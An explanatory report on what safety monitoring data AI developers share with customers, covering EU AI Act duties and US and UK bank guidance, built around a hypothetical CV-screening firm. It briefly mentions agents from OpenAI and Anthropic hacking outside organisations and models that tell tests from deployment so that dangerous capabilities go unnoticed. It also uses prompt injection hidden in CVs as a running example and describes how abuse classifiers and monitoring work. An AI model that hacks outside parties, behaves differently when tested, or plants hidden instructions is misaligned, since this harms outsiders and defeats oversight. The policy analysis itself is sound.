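# Sharing AI safety monitoring data with customers: what developers can show and what regulators ask for

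## What a safety dashboard shows and who lacks the information

A hosted AI model runs on computers owned by the company that trained it or by a cloud company. Other businesses use it by sending text over the internet and getting text back. They avoid the cost of training a model, but they depend on someone else to measure how the model behaves, how people misuse it and how well its safeguards work. A safety dashboard is a regularly updated display of such measurements.

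A developer is a company that trains a model and offers it to others (the European Union's AI Act calls it a provider of a general-purpose AI model). A downstream provider builds that model into an AI system, and a deployer uses an AI system in its work without having built it. The customer safety team is the group at either kind of business that is responsible for the safe use of the model. A company can hold several roles at once. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and supplies the application. Mistral, by contrast, developed a model that Microsoft hosts.

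A hypothetical firm screens job applications for employers. An employer uploads the applications for a vacancy, and the firm's software sends each one to a hosted model with the job description. The model returns a summary and a score, which the employer's recruiters use to decide whom to interview. The firm sends one million requests a month. It is a downstream provider, and the employers are deployers. The applicants have the most to lose from a bad score, but they have no contract with the model's developer.

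### The path of a request

A request starts in the firm's own application. The application adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the firm wrote, such as "score only against the job description and disregard names." It may also add documents. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the host can add them instead. Microsoft says the service fetches relevant material from a data source the customer has connected and puts it into the prompt before the model processes anything.

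The host's software then routes the request to a data centre and a running copy of the model, and sometimes to a different model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards could block queries about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5% of sessions. A job-screening firm would rarely trigger the fallback, though an application for a post in a virology laboratory might. The firm therefore can't be sure from the model name in its code which model produced a given score.

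A request leaves no record in the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn a prompt into an answer. The record is in logs, which can include results from safety classifiers, separate programs that score text for signs of harm. Microsoft runs classifiers on prompts and outputs, assigns each detected harm a category and severity level, and feeds the results into a second system that looks for patterns of abuse. OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs by default for all use of its API. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed to prevent harm.

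Who can read those logs depends on where the customer bought access. Microsoft states that prompts and outputs on Azure are not available to OpenAI or the other developers whose models it hosts this way, and that its own employees do any necessary human review. AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, changed its terms for one model, Claude Fable 5, between June and November. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted the model on Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. For earlier Claude models, the data had stayed inside AWS. By November, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated that AWS stores Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, carries out any human review itself and shares none of the retained text with outside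 developers.

Under default settings the division looks roughly like this.

| Part of the service | Customer | Cloud host, where there is one | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Users, purpose, and what people do with the answer | Only the text that arrives | Only the text that arrives on its own service |
| System prompt and added documents | Full text of what it sends | Full text during processing | Full text on its own service; none on Azure |
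| Routing | The model name it asked for, plus any identifier in the response | The region and version that served the request | The same, on its own service |
| Model weights | Nothing | The running model, without its training history | Training records and internal tests |
| Safety classifiers | Refusals, errors, delays and some alerts | Scores and patterns across its customers | The same, on its own service |
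| Logs | Its own requests and responses, if it keeps them | Traffic it retains from its customers | Traffic it retains on its own service |

Customers see the least about the classifiers. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access. Some customers can also receive alerts about individual requests. According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, each alert gives the time, the model, a request number and one of four types, such as potentially unintended data access. It also has a short reason, which is left blank for customers whose content OpenAI does not retain. It includes no score or threshold. Answers may also be delayed by an extra check, but OpenAI warns in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a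 notice of such a check does not by itself mean a violation. Customers cannot tell from these signals whether the number they receive is high.

### What separates a dashboard from its neighbours

Companies already publish several things that a buyer could mistake for a safety dashboard. The most common is the uptime page, which shows whether the service is running. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts monitoring into six categories. An uptime page falls under operational monitoring, which checks whether the system maintains consistent service. It does not cover security monitoring, which checks where the system is open to attack and misuse. The screening tool could run without interruption while applicants hid instructions in their CVs that raised their scores.

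A system card is a document that a developer issues with a new model, describing its intended uses, its limits and the results of safety tests. Rao and colleagues point out that most testing before release takes place in controlled settings, which lack the variety of real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A system card is still the best starting point for a customer, but it cannot show what has happened since release.

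Usage reports cover real traffic. They count who uses a model and for what, so one might show what share of requests involve recruitment. The safeguards' failure rate on those requests is a separate measurement. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that Anthropic and OpenAI have released high-level anonymised usage statistics, but judge disclosure overall to be limited.

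To interpret a dashboard figure, the customer has to know what the developer counted, over which period, for which model version and in whose traffic. The simplest example is the flag rate, the share of requests or sessions that a detector marks as possibly harmful. If the detector changes in March, the flag rate for April measures something different from the flag rate for February.

### Three kinds of information after release

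Stein and colleagues divide information about a model in use into three kinds. Hosts usually hold integration and usage information, which covers where businesses have built in the model and how much they use it. Examples include request volumes by sector or region and minutes of downtime. Application makers usually hold application use information, which covers what people do with a particular product. It includes the purpose of a request, the tools the system can reach and, with users' consent, anonymised conversations. Incident and impact information covers harm, near misses and wider effects on society, and outside observation is often the better source for it.

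This scheme puts misuse statistics, such as declined requests and closed accounts, under incidents and impact. They fit there a little awkwardly, because outsiders fill the rest of that category from news reports, surveys and complaints, but only a company with access to the traffic can count these. They would also be the core of most safety dashboards, since they are the figures a customer safety team wants most.

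These kinds of data are most useful in combination. Stein and colleagues give the example of CV screening, where discrimination in a few AI systems may spread to all the companies that use them. An employer's records might reveal a skewed shortlist, but only usage figures by sector could show that the same model is used for much of the hiring in that industry.

Each of the three can be customer-level, drawn only from one customer's own traffic, or service-wide, drawn from all customers' traffic together. If the screening firm learns that its flag rate is 0.3%, or 3,000 flagged requests a month, it has enough to investigate but cannot tell whether similar businesses see 300 or 30,000. A service-wide rate would not answer that question either, because programming help and casual conversation may make up most of that traffic. The firm needs to see its own rate beside the rate for comparable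 traffic.

### Why each side lacks what the other has

Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, so Anthropic requires at least 30 days' data retention by default for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives similar reasons: people probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or pass off threats as routine research. As a rough illustration, if a hidden-instruction attack appeared in one in ten million requests, spread evenly over a service, the screening firm would see it about once in ten months and would probably take it for an oddity. A company that handles ten billion requests a month would see it a thousand times each month.

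However, that company may be the cloud host rather than the developer. If the host does not share the traffic data, the developer cannot include it in a dashboard, and a customer that wants cross-customer figures may need to ask the host instead.

The developer lacks different information. It can read a CV and a score, but it does not know that the recruiter then rejected a stronger candidate, or that the rejected candidates were mostly over fifty. Citing earlier work, Rao and colleagues write that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and shares what it finds. They also cite legal obstacles to sharing, since activity logs may contain personal data and privacy promises to business customers can prevent it. Technical tools can trace a problem to a user's account, but not to an affected person who has no account. OpenAI recommends that customers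 attach a stable, scrambled identifier to each end user, which allows it to block one abusive account without cutting off the whole business. For the screening firm, that account might belong to a recruiter, while the harm falls on an applicant.

The customer's own records are often less complete than it assumes. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that business systems commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, retrieved documents, configuration or thresholds that shaped a result. The organisation legally required to explain a decision may then be unable to reconstruct it.

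Two recent designs would change who sees some of this information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes a system in which Anthropic's automated detection runs over logs in the customer's own cloud storage, and any flags go straight to the customer's reviewers. In OpenAI's version, previewed in August, the customer receives full alerts while OpenAI sees only the category and severity, unless the customer chooses to share more. Both designs would give the screening firm much better customer-level data, but neither company promises a comparison with other customers in its announcement. If many businesses adopt these designs, developers will still be able to count alerts by category, but their staff will have fewer of the underlying texts to check whether the alerts were right.

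### What the screening firm cannot find out alone

The firm can test its software on sample CVs, compare scores between groups of applicants and ask employers about complaints. These checks are valuable, and no developer could do them as well. They leave its safety team with questions that need someone else's records:

- Which version of the model produced a given score, and did routing send any requests to another model?
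- How many of the month's million requests did the safety classifiers flag or block, and how many of those were ordinary applications?
- How much harmful or manipulated text do the classifiers miss?
- Is the firm's flag rate unusual for recruitment traffic?
- Have other customers met hidden instructions in CVs, and does the current model resist them?
- When scores shifted in a particular week, had the developer or host changed the model, a classifier or a threshold?
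- Do the published safety tests describe the configuration that serves the firm?

An auditor asks the same questions in a life-cycle audit, which checks evidence from a model's design, testing, release, operation, changes and retirement. At the design stage, the auditor looks at the purpose that the developer and the firm each set and the uses they ruled out. The auditor then needs the safety evaluations from testing, the exact conditions under which the developer ran them, and release records linking the tested version to the one customers receive. For operation, the auditor needs flag rates and incident records from the developer or host, and the firm's own data on scores and hiring outcomes. The auditor also needs dated records of any new model versions, prompts and thresholds. At retirement, the auditor asks how the firm moved to a replacement and which records outlast the old model.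 Ziosi and colleagues note that some risk-management standards stress comparing predicted with actual outcomes, and an auditor can use this comparison to connect evidence from different stages. For example, if the developer's tests predicted that the model would ignore instructions hidden in documents, the auditor can check a year of screening traffic to see whether it did.

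## What European Union law obliges developers to tell customers

The screening firm's claim to information from the model's developer rests mainly on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which are used in areas where errors can seriously harm people. The Act lists recruitment as one of these areas.

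In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The preamble cites delays in technical standards and national supervision as reasons for the change. The high-risk rules for recruitment and other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028 to comply, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Model developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

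The firm can therefore ask for documentation about the model now, but the Act's rules on helping it run a high-risk system will not apply for another year.

### What a downstream provider must receive

Paragraph 1(b) of *Article 53*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, sets out the duty that applies now. A developer must draw up documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build its model into an AI system. The documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, and contain at least everything on a fixed list.

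The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* mostly describes the model as a product. It covers the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the licence and how the developer distributes the model. It also covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the tools and instructions needed for integration. The last item is information about the data used for training, testing and validation, including where it came from and how the developer curated it.

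The list includes little about how the model behaves in use, and no test results, flag rates, safeguard error rates or logs. Test results go in a separate file under Article 53(1)(a), which the developer prepares for the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models) and national authorities. Both receive the file on request, but customers have no matching right to it.

The firm's better argument is that the list is only a minimum. If a developer knows that its model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in uploaded documents, documentation that omits this seems unlikely to give a screening company a good understanding of the model's limitations. The duty to keep the documentation up to date also helps the firm, since a model can change after the firm has built its product. However, the article sets no deadline for updates and does not require the developer to tell customers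 about them.

Article 53 concerns the model, which does not include safety classifiers, so a developer could argue that a new classifier threshold changes the service but not the model. The documentation duty also exempts models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, except for the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. EUbusiness notes that developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line, so a firm that still uses a model from early 2025 may have to wait for its documentation.

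### Why an employer has a weaker claim

The developer must give this documentation to providers of AI systems who intend to integrate the model. An employer that buys the finished screening tool does not integrate the model, so Article 53 gives it no right to information from the developer. The employer has to rely on the screening firm. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 13 requires that firm to give deployers information about the system, but the firm cannot pass on what it fails to obtain from the developer.

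As a result, a bank that screens 200,000 applicants a year with a purchased tool has no direct claim to the model's documentation, while a start-up with three customers does because it built the tool.

An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. This could happen to a human resources department that subscribes to a general office assistant and starts using it to rank candidates. It would then have far more obligations, and some rights to help from the assistant's supplier.

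### The 14-day limit in the Code of Practice

Article 53 does not say how a customer should ask for more information or how long the developer has to answer. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers some of what it leaves out. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool written by independent experts. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

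The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, sets out the relevant commitments. Under Measure 1.2, signatories publish contact details through which downstream providers can request information. They give these providers the current version of the documentation meant for them, and answer requests for additional information the providers need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their integration and to comply with the Act. Signatories must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request except in exceptional circumstances.

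Suppose the firm writes on 1 March to ask how often the model follows instructions embedded in documents and which version the developer tested. A signatory should reply by 15 March. The request is strong because it concerns a limitation of the model and affects the firm's design decision about whether it needs its own filter for CVs. The developer could much more easily refuse a request for "all safety metrics", since the firm could hardly show that it needs all of them.

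A developer might also resist sharing detailed safety data by pointing to the wording of Measure 1.2, which joins the two purposes, understanding the model and complying with the Act, with "and". Until December 2027 the firm has few duties under the Act that would require such data, so a developer could argue that the firm does not yet need it for the second purpose. That reading seems narrow, because the firm has to design its product before the high-risk rules start.

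Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. Both Article 53 and Measure 1.2 protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, and neither specifies how a developer must justify a refusal. A classifier's exact threshold is plausibly a trade secret, and publishing it could also help attackers. It is harder to make either objection to a plain warning that the classifier sometimes blocks ordinary applications for laboratory jobs.

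Under the transparency chapter, signatories keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, which is particularly useful to an auditor. But they promise customers only the most recent version, so the firm should save each copy it receives and record the date.

Signing the Code does not create a contract with customers, but if a developer ignores a request, the downstream provider can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) of the Act. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July 2026. The complainant must identify itself, explain why it counts as a downstream provider and give reasons for the complaint, with evidence if possible. The Commission promises to examine the complaint, but not to obtain the missing information. Customers of a developer that has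 not signed the Code can also complain, but they would have to rely on Article 53 itself, without the Code's 14-day limit.

### Help with high-risk systems from December 2027

The July amendments made Article 25 more specific. Its second paragraph deals with the human resources department in the earlier example, which turned an office assistant into a high-risk system. The assistant's supplier is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate closely with the new one. The amended text specifies three forms of help, where they are relevant to compliance:

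- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets the provider's obligations;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The supplier can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use, which the supplier writes, may be enough, so this exception could leave the paragraph with little practical effect for general-purpose products.

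The screening firm probably cannot use this paragraph, because it binds the company that first supplied an AI *system*, and the firm bought access to a *model* and built the system itself. The distinction is less clear if the firm builds on a hosted product with its own interface, document search and guardrails, because that product may count as a system.

Paragraph 4 fits the firm's position much better. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amended wording expressly names suppliers of AI models. It exempts most free and open-source components but not general-purpose models. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. The parties must otherwise settle the contents themselves.

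*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how this could work. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are companies, regulators and universities. CERRE says the series received "support and/or input" from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and that they bear no responsibility for the contents. The connection is still relevant because Microsoft sells access to hosted models and would owe some of the duties under discussion, and several of the paper's recommendations would narrow those duties.

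Paragraph 4 has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use, but Schnurr recommends allowing them to exclude it in their terms. The exclusion would fail if the supplier had a contract concerning the high-risk system and its conduct showed that it knew of the use and accepted it. This is a proposal about how to interpret the law, and the AI Office may not adopt it. The firm should still read the developer's terms before it builds anything, because a company that breaches a ban on recruitment use will be in a poor position to demand help with recruitment.

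A second problem arises when the firm buys the model through a cloud company. The Act's wording suggests a direct agreement between the firm and each supplier, but the firm may have no contract with the developer. Schnurr recommends passing requests along the chain of existing contracts, so the firm would ask the cloud host and the host would ask the developer. This would work well for logs and classifier results, which the host often already holds, but less well for questions about training or safety tests, because the article specifies almost nothing about what the developer owes the host.

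Whether developers can withhold trade secrets under paragraph 4 of Article 25 is also unsettled. Paragraph 5 protects trade secrets in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. Schnurr relies on Recital 88, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, which says that suppliers should not have to compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets. A developer will cite the recital, but a customer can reply that the article itself contains no such limit.

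### Which of the firm's duties depend on upstream data

Schnurr lists information that suppliers could share for each of several duties that fall on providers of high-risk AI systems. Schnurr calls these lists "initial proposals" for further discussion, and they do not replace official guidance. They do show how much of a provider's compliance work depends on its suppliers' records.

| Article | Duty | What Schnurr proposes that suppliers could share |
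|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce risks throughout the system's life | The model's intended purpose, risks the supplier has identified, its countermeasures and the scope of its tests |
| 12 and 19, records | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs under the provider's control | Whether logs exist at the level of the model, and relevant logs when the provider suspects a risk or needs them for monitoring |
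| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level and perform consistently over the system's life | Average performance and how it varies, causes of decline, test methods, possible errors, vulnerabilities, safeguards and patches |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data after release | Significant changes in purpose, risks, limitations or vulnerabilities, answers to questions about problems, and updates |

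Article 9 requires the firm to assess the risk that an applicant hides instructions in a CV. The firm can test a few hundred such CVs itself. But its assessment may miss the most important case if the developer has run thousands of attacks, found that one form of hidden text usually succeeds, and not told the firm.

The rules on records have a more basic gap, because Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control. Schnurr points out that these typically exclude the logs of a model used through an interface. The firm could therefore comply fully and still have no record of the model version behind each score.

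Article 15 requires consistent performance over time. If the firm measures accuracy in January and the developer updates the model in July, the January figure applies only to the old version, and the firm may not know to test again. Schnurr suggests that suppliers tell customers about such changes without being asked, since customers may not realise there is anything to ask about. The firm would also use this information in its monitoring after release under Article 72, which involves collecting and reviewing data on performance and risks once a system is in use.

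The paper's lists omit Article 26 because it binds deployers. Under that article, employers will have to monitor the tool according to the firm's instructions, report risks they notice and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Good instructions also depend on information from the model's developer. If long CVs make the model less reliable, an employer can watch for this only if the developer has told the firm and the firm has put it in the manual. Schnurr also covers data governance and serious incidents, and proposes that suppliers share incidents found in other customers' systems built on the same model.

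According to the paper, a customer's request should serve a specific duty under the Act, be necessary for that duty and stay within what current practice supports. The supplier must at least provide relevant information that the customer "cannot reasonably obtain by its own means." The more a component affects the system's risks, the more a customer can reasonably ask about it. Both criteria favour the screening firm, because the model writes the score and so accounts for much of the risk, and because the firm cannot count the harmful text that the host's classifiers miss.

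### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can obtain much more information than any customer can. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to request a developer's full documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the developer risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks, *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model itself. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code", and appoint independent experts. The detailed procedure took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

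Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with technical discussions and may use its formal powers if those are not enough.

None of this lets customers see what the AI Office learns, because the Act treats the documentation that authorities obtain as confidential. The AI Office supervises the model, but a national authority will normally supervise the screening tool, because the firm and the developer are separate businesses. Measure 1.2 provides for the AI Office to request model information that a national authority needs to check a high-risk system built on the model. The firm could therefore benefit indirectly, because an inspector examining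 the screening tool might see the developer's test results even if the firm has not.

The Commission was quick to use these powers, sending its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security, the access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also gives the figure of more than 30 but doesn't separate the two subjects, so readers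 could wrongly conclude that all of these companies had to explain their safety monitoring.

In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), adds that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. These accounts describe requests and warnings but no fines.

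The requests show that the Commission cares about monitoring after release. It asked developers to explain this monitoring to the Commission, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it also asked them to show it to customers.

### What the screening firm can insist on

The table applies these rules to the seven questions that the firm cannot answer alone. It assumes a recent model from a developer that has signed the Code. The last column is tentative because Article 25 has not yet applied to anyone.

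| The firm's question | Today | From 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Which model version produced a score, and did routing change it? | Can insist on current model documentation; must negotiate for records of single requests | Good claim to relevant logs when it suspects a risk |
| How many requests did classifiers flag or block, and how many were ordinary? | Must negotiate | Reasonable claim if false alarms affect the tool's accuracy |
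| How much harmful text do classifiers miss? | Must negotiate | Some claim, against strong security and trade-secret objections |
| Is its flag rate unusual for recruitment? | Must negotiate | Must still negotiate |
| Do hidden instructions in CVs work, and have other customers met them? | Can insist on known weaknesses of the model; must negotiate for other customers' experience | Better claim to news of serious incidents elsewhere |
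| Did a change in the model, a classifier or a threshold shift the scores? | Can insist on updated model documentation; must negotiate for the rest | Good claim to notice of changes that affect accuracy or risk |
| Do the published tests match the version it uses? | Can ask under the 14-day rule, with a fair chance | Good claim to test methods and scope |

The firm has the strongest claim to information about specific weaknesses of the model. Its claim to information about classifiers should improve in 2027, since Article 25(4) covers tools, services and components as well as models. The firm will probably still have to negotiate for a comparison of its traffic with that of other recruitment companies. The comparison would be very useful, but the firm can meet its duties without it, and its competitors have their own claims to confidentiality.

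None of these provisions requires a dashboard. The closest phrase is "targeted technical access" in Article 25(2). The text connects that access with testing and validation, so it more naturally means a chance to examine the system than a permanent view of the developer's internal monitoring figures. The duty also falls on suppliers of systems, who can exclude it in their terms. Article 72 requires continuous monitoring, but the firm has to do it itself.

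A developer could still use a dashboard to fulfill a written agreement under Article 25(4). For figures that change every week, such as flag rates, a dashboard would probably be easier for both sides than a series of letters, but a monthly file with the same figures could satisfy the law equally well. What satisfies the law may change over time, because the help a supplier must give under paragraph 4 depends on the "generally acknowledged state of the art." If most large developers offered their customers safety dashboards by 2028, a firm whose supplier sent only an annual PDF could argue that it was getting less than the Act requires.

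## What bank, health, procurement and frontier AI rules ask for

Outside the AI Act, few rules give a business a right to information from the developer of a model it uses. Bank regulators mostly hold the bank responsible for understanding what it buys, and leave it to get the information by contract. US health care rules place the duty on the company that sells the medical software, and federal purchasing rules place it on the agency that buys. California and New York regulate developers directly, but require them to report to the public and the state, which gives customers no special access.

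### US guidance on models in banks

Suppose a US bank buys two tools for its lending business. A statistical model estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and a hosted language model reads the borrower's accounts and drafts a memo for the loan officer. US guidance on model risk now covers the statistical model but not the language model.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The OCC supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks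 by itself, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other kinds of AI.

For the default model, the regulators consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the vendor's design, development data and performance. The bank should also keep checking the model's accuracy, partly by comparing its outputs with what happened. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default and 60 of them defaulted instead of about 20, the bank can see the problem in its own records, but it has to ask the vendor to find out whether the model was altered or the economy changed. The regulators acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data and methodology as proprietary.

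A bank that asks a developer for monitoring data has little legal backing. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the regulators promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and its older bulletins on credit scoring and anti-money-laundering models.

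The footnote gives the memo writer only a general statement that the bank's own risk management should determine the controls. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers must themselves sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents. In April the OCC promised a formal request for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future." In July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's review, still described that request as planned. The request would not create any duties. Agencies use such requests to gather views before they decide whether to act, as The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) points out.

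### What a bank can do when a supplier refuses

Separate guidance on third-party risk does cover the memo writer, because it applies to all of a bank's suppliers. The OCC (2023) and its fellow regulators currently recommend closer oversight of suppliers that support critical activities. These include activities that could expose the bank to significant risk if the supplier fails, or that significantly affect customers. Each bank decides which of its activities are critical.

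Before signing, the bank reviews the supplier's controls, security tests and record of fixing problems. It may read an independent auditor's report, but should consider whether the report is relevant to the service it is buying. KPMG's *Third Party Risk Management Final Interagency Guidance* (2023) lists performance measures, access to data and a right to audit among the subjects for the contract.

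The guidance also covers cases where a supplier is unwilling or not permitted to share what the bank requests, which is when a customer safety team is likely to need it. The regulators advise the bank to document what it could not find out, understand the resulting risk and consider how to reduce it. The bank could look for other information, add controls or monitoring, or choose another supplier.

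So if the developer will not reveal how often its classifiers miss harmful text, the bank can probably still satisfy the guidance by recording that the figure is missing, testing the memo writer on old loan files and having an officer check one memo in ten against the accounts.

The bank's position may soon weaken. On 11 September 2026, the regulators and the agency that supervises credit unions proposed a replacement for the 2023 guidance and asked for comments, as announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that comments are now due by 16 December and that the regulators will withdraw the 2023 guidance once the new text is final.

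Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the proposal as less detailed and more deferential to banks. The proposal drops the lists of factors to consider in contract negotiation and ongoing monitoring. Examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, and a bank could decide that other factors make up for a supplier's inability to share information. A bank's purchasing team would therefore have less official guidance to cite when a developer is reluctant to share information.

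The proposal also replaces critical activities with "higher-risk" relationships. According to the firm, these are relationships whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or, with material likelihood, material harm to the bank's finances. The word "disruption" fits language models badly, because the memo writer is more likely to keep running and start leaving out debts than to stop, as a failed payment system does. A bank could read the definition broadly enough to include those omissions, but a bank that wanted to do less could argue that they aren't disruptions.

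Campbell (2026) reported in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that regulators think core service providers, the companies that run banks' basic account systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. A small bank that uses a large developer's model is in a similar position, since it has little bargaining power and would find it expensive to leave.

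Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) describes the FDIC's exploratory plans for an independent body that would help certify whether suppliers meet federal guidelines on third-party risk. Certification could spare a developer from answering the same questions for many banks. But a certificate awarded in January would not help a bank explain why its memos got worse in June, so the bank would still need dated performance data.

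### What bank examiners may look for

The OCC has since given its examiners more specific guidance on generative AI in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a supervisory framework issued on 4 November. Following a recent executive order, the agency uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI as well as its future capabilities. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC tells examiners to consider the consequences of a failure ahead of technical sophistication, so a simple agent that can start payments may need stronger controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

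Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The framework does, however, show what an examiner may ask about. A bank might document what a system is allowed to do and which data it can access, and reassess the system after a material change. Monitoring may include "in-line real time observability" and may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

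This comes closest of all the US banking texts to describing a dashboard. But it concerns the bank's monitoring of its own use, and the reporting it describes is largely internal. A bank would still struggle to follow these suggestions unless the developer told it about material changes and about rare failures that other customers had encountered.

*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group has published similar material, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many smaller lenders could face these questions even though the model-risk guidance mostly concerns large ones.

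### The UK asks for validation and the EU for audit rights

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' safety and soundness, defines "model" more broadly. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. The definition includes models with qualitative outputs, and the 2023 text does not exclude generative AI. At a London bank, the memo writer could therefore fall under the same principles as the default model.

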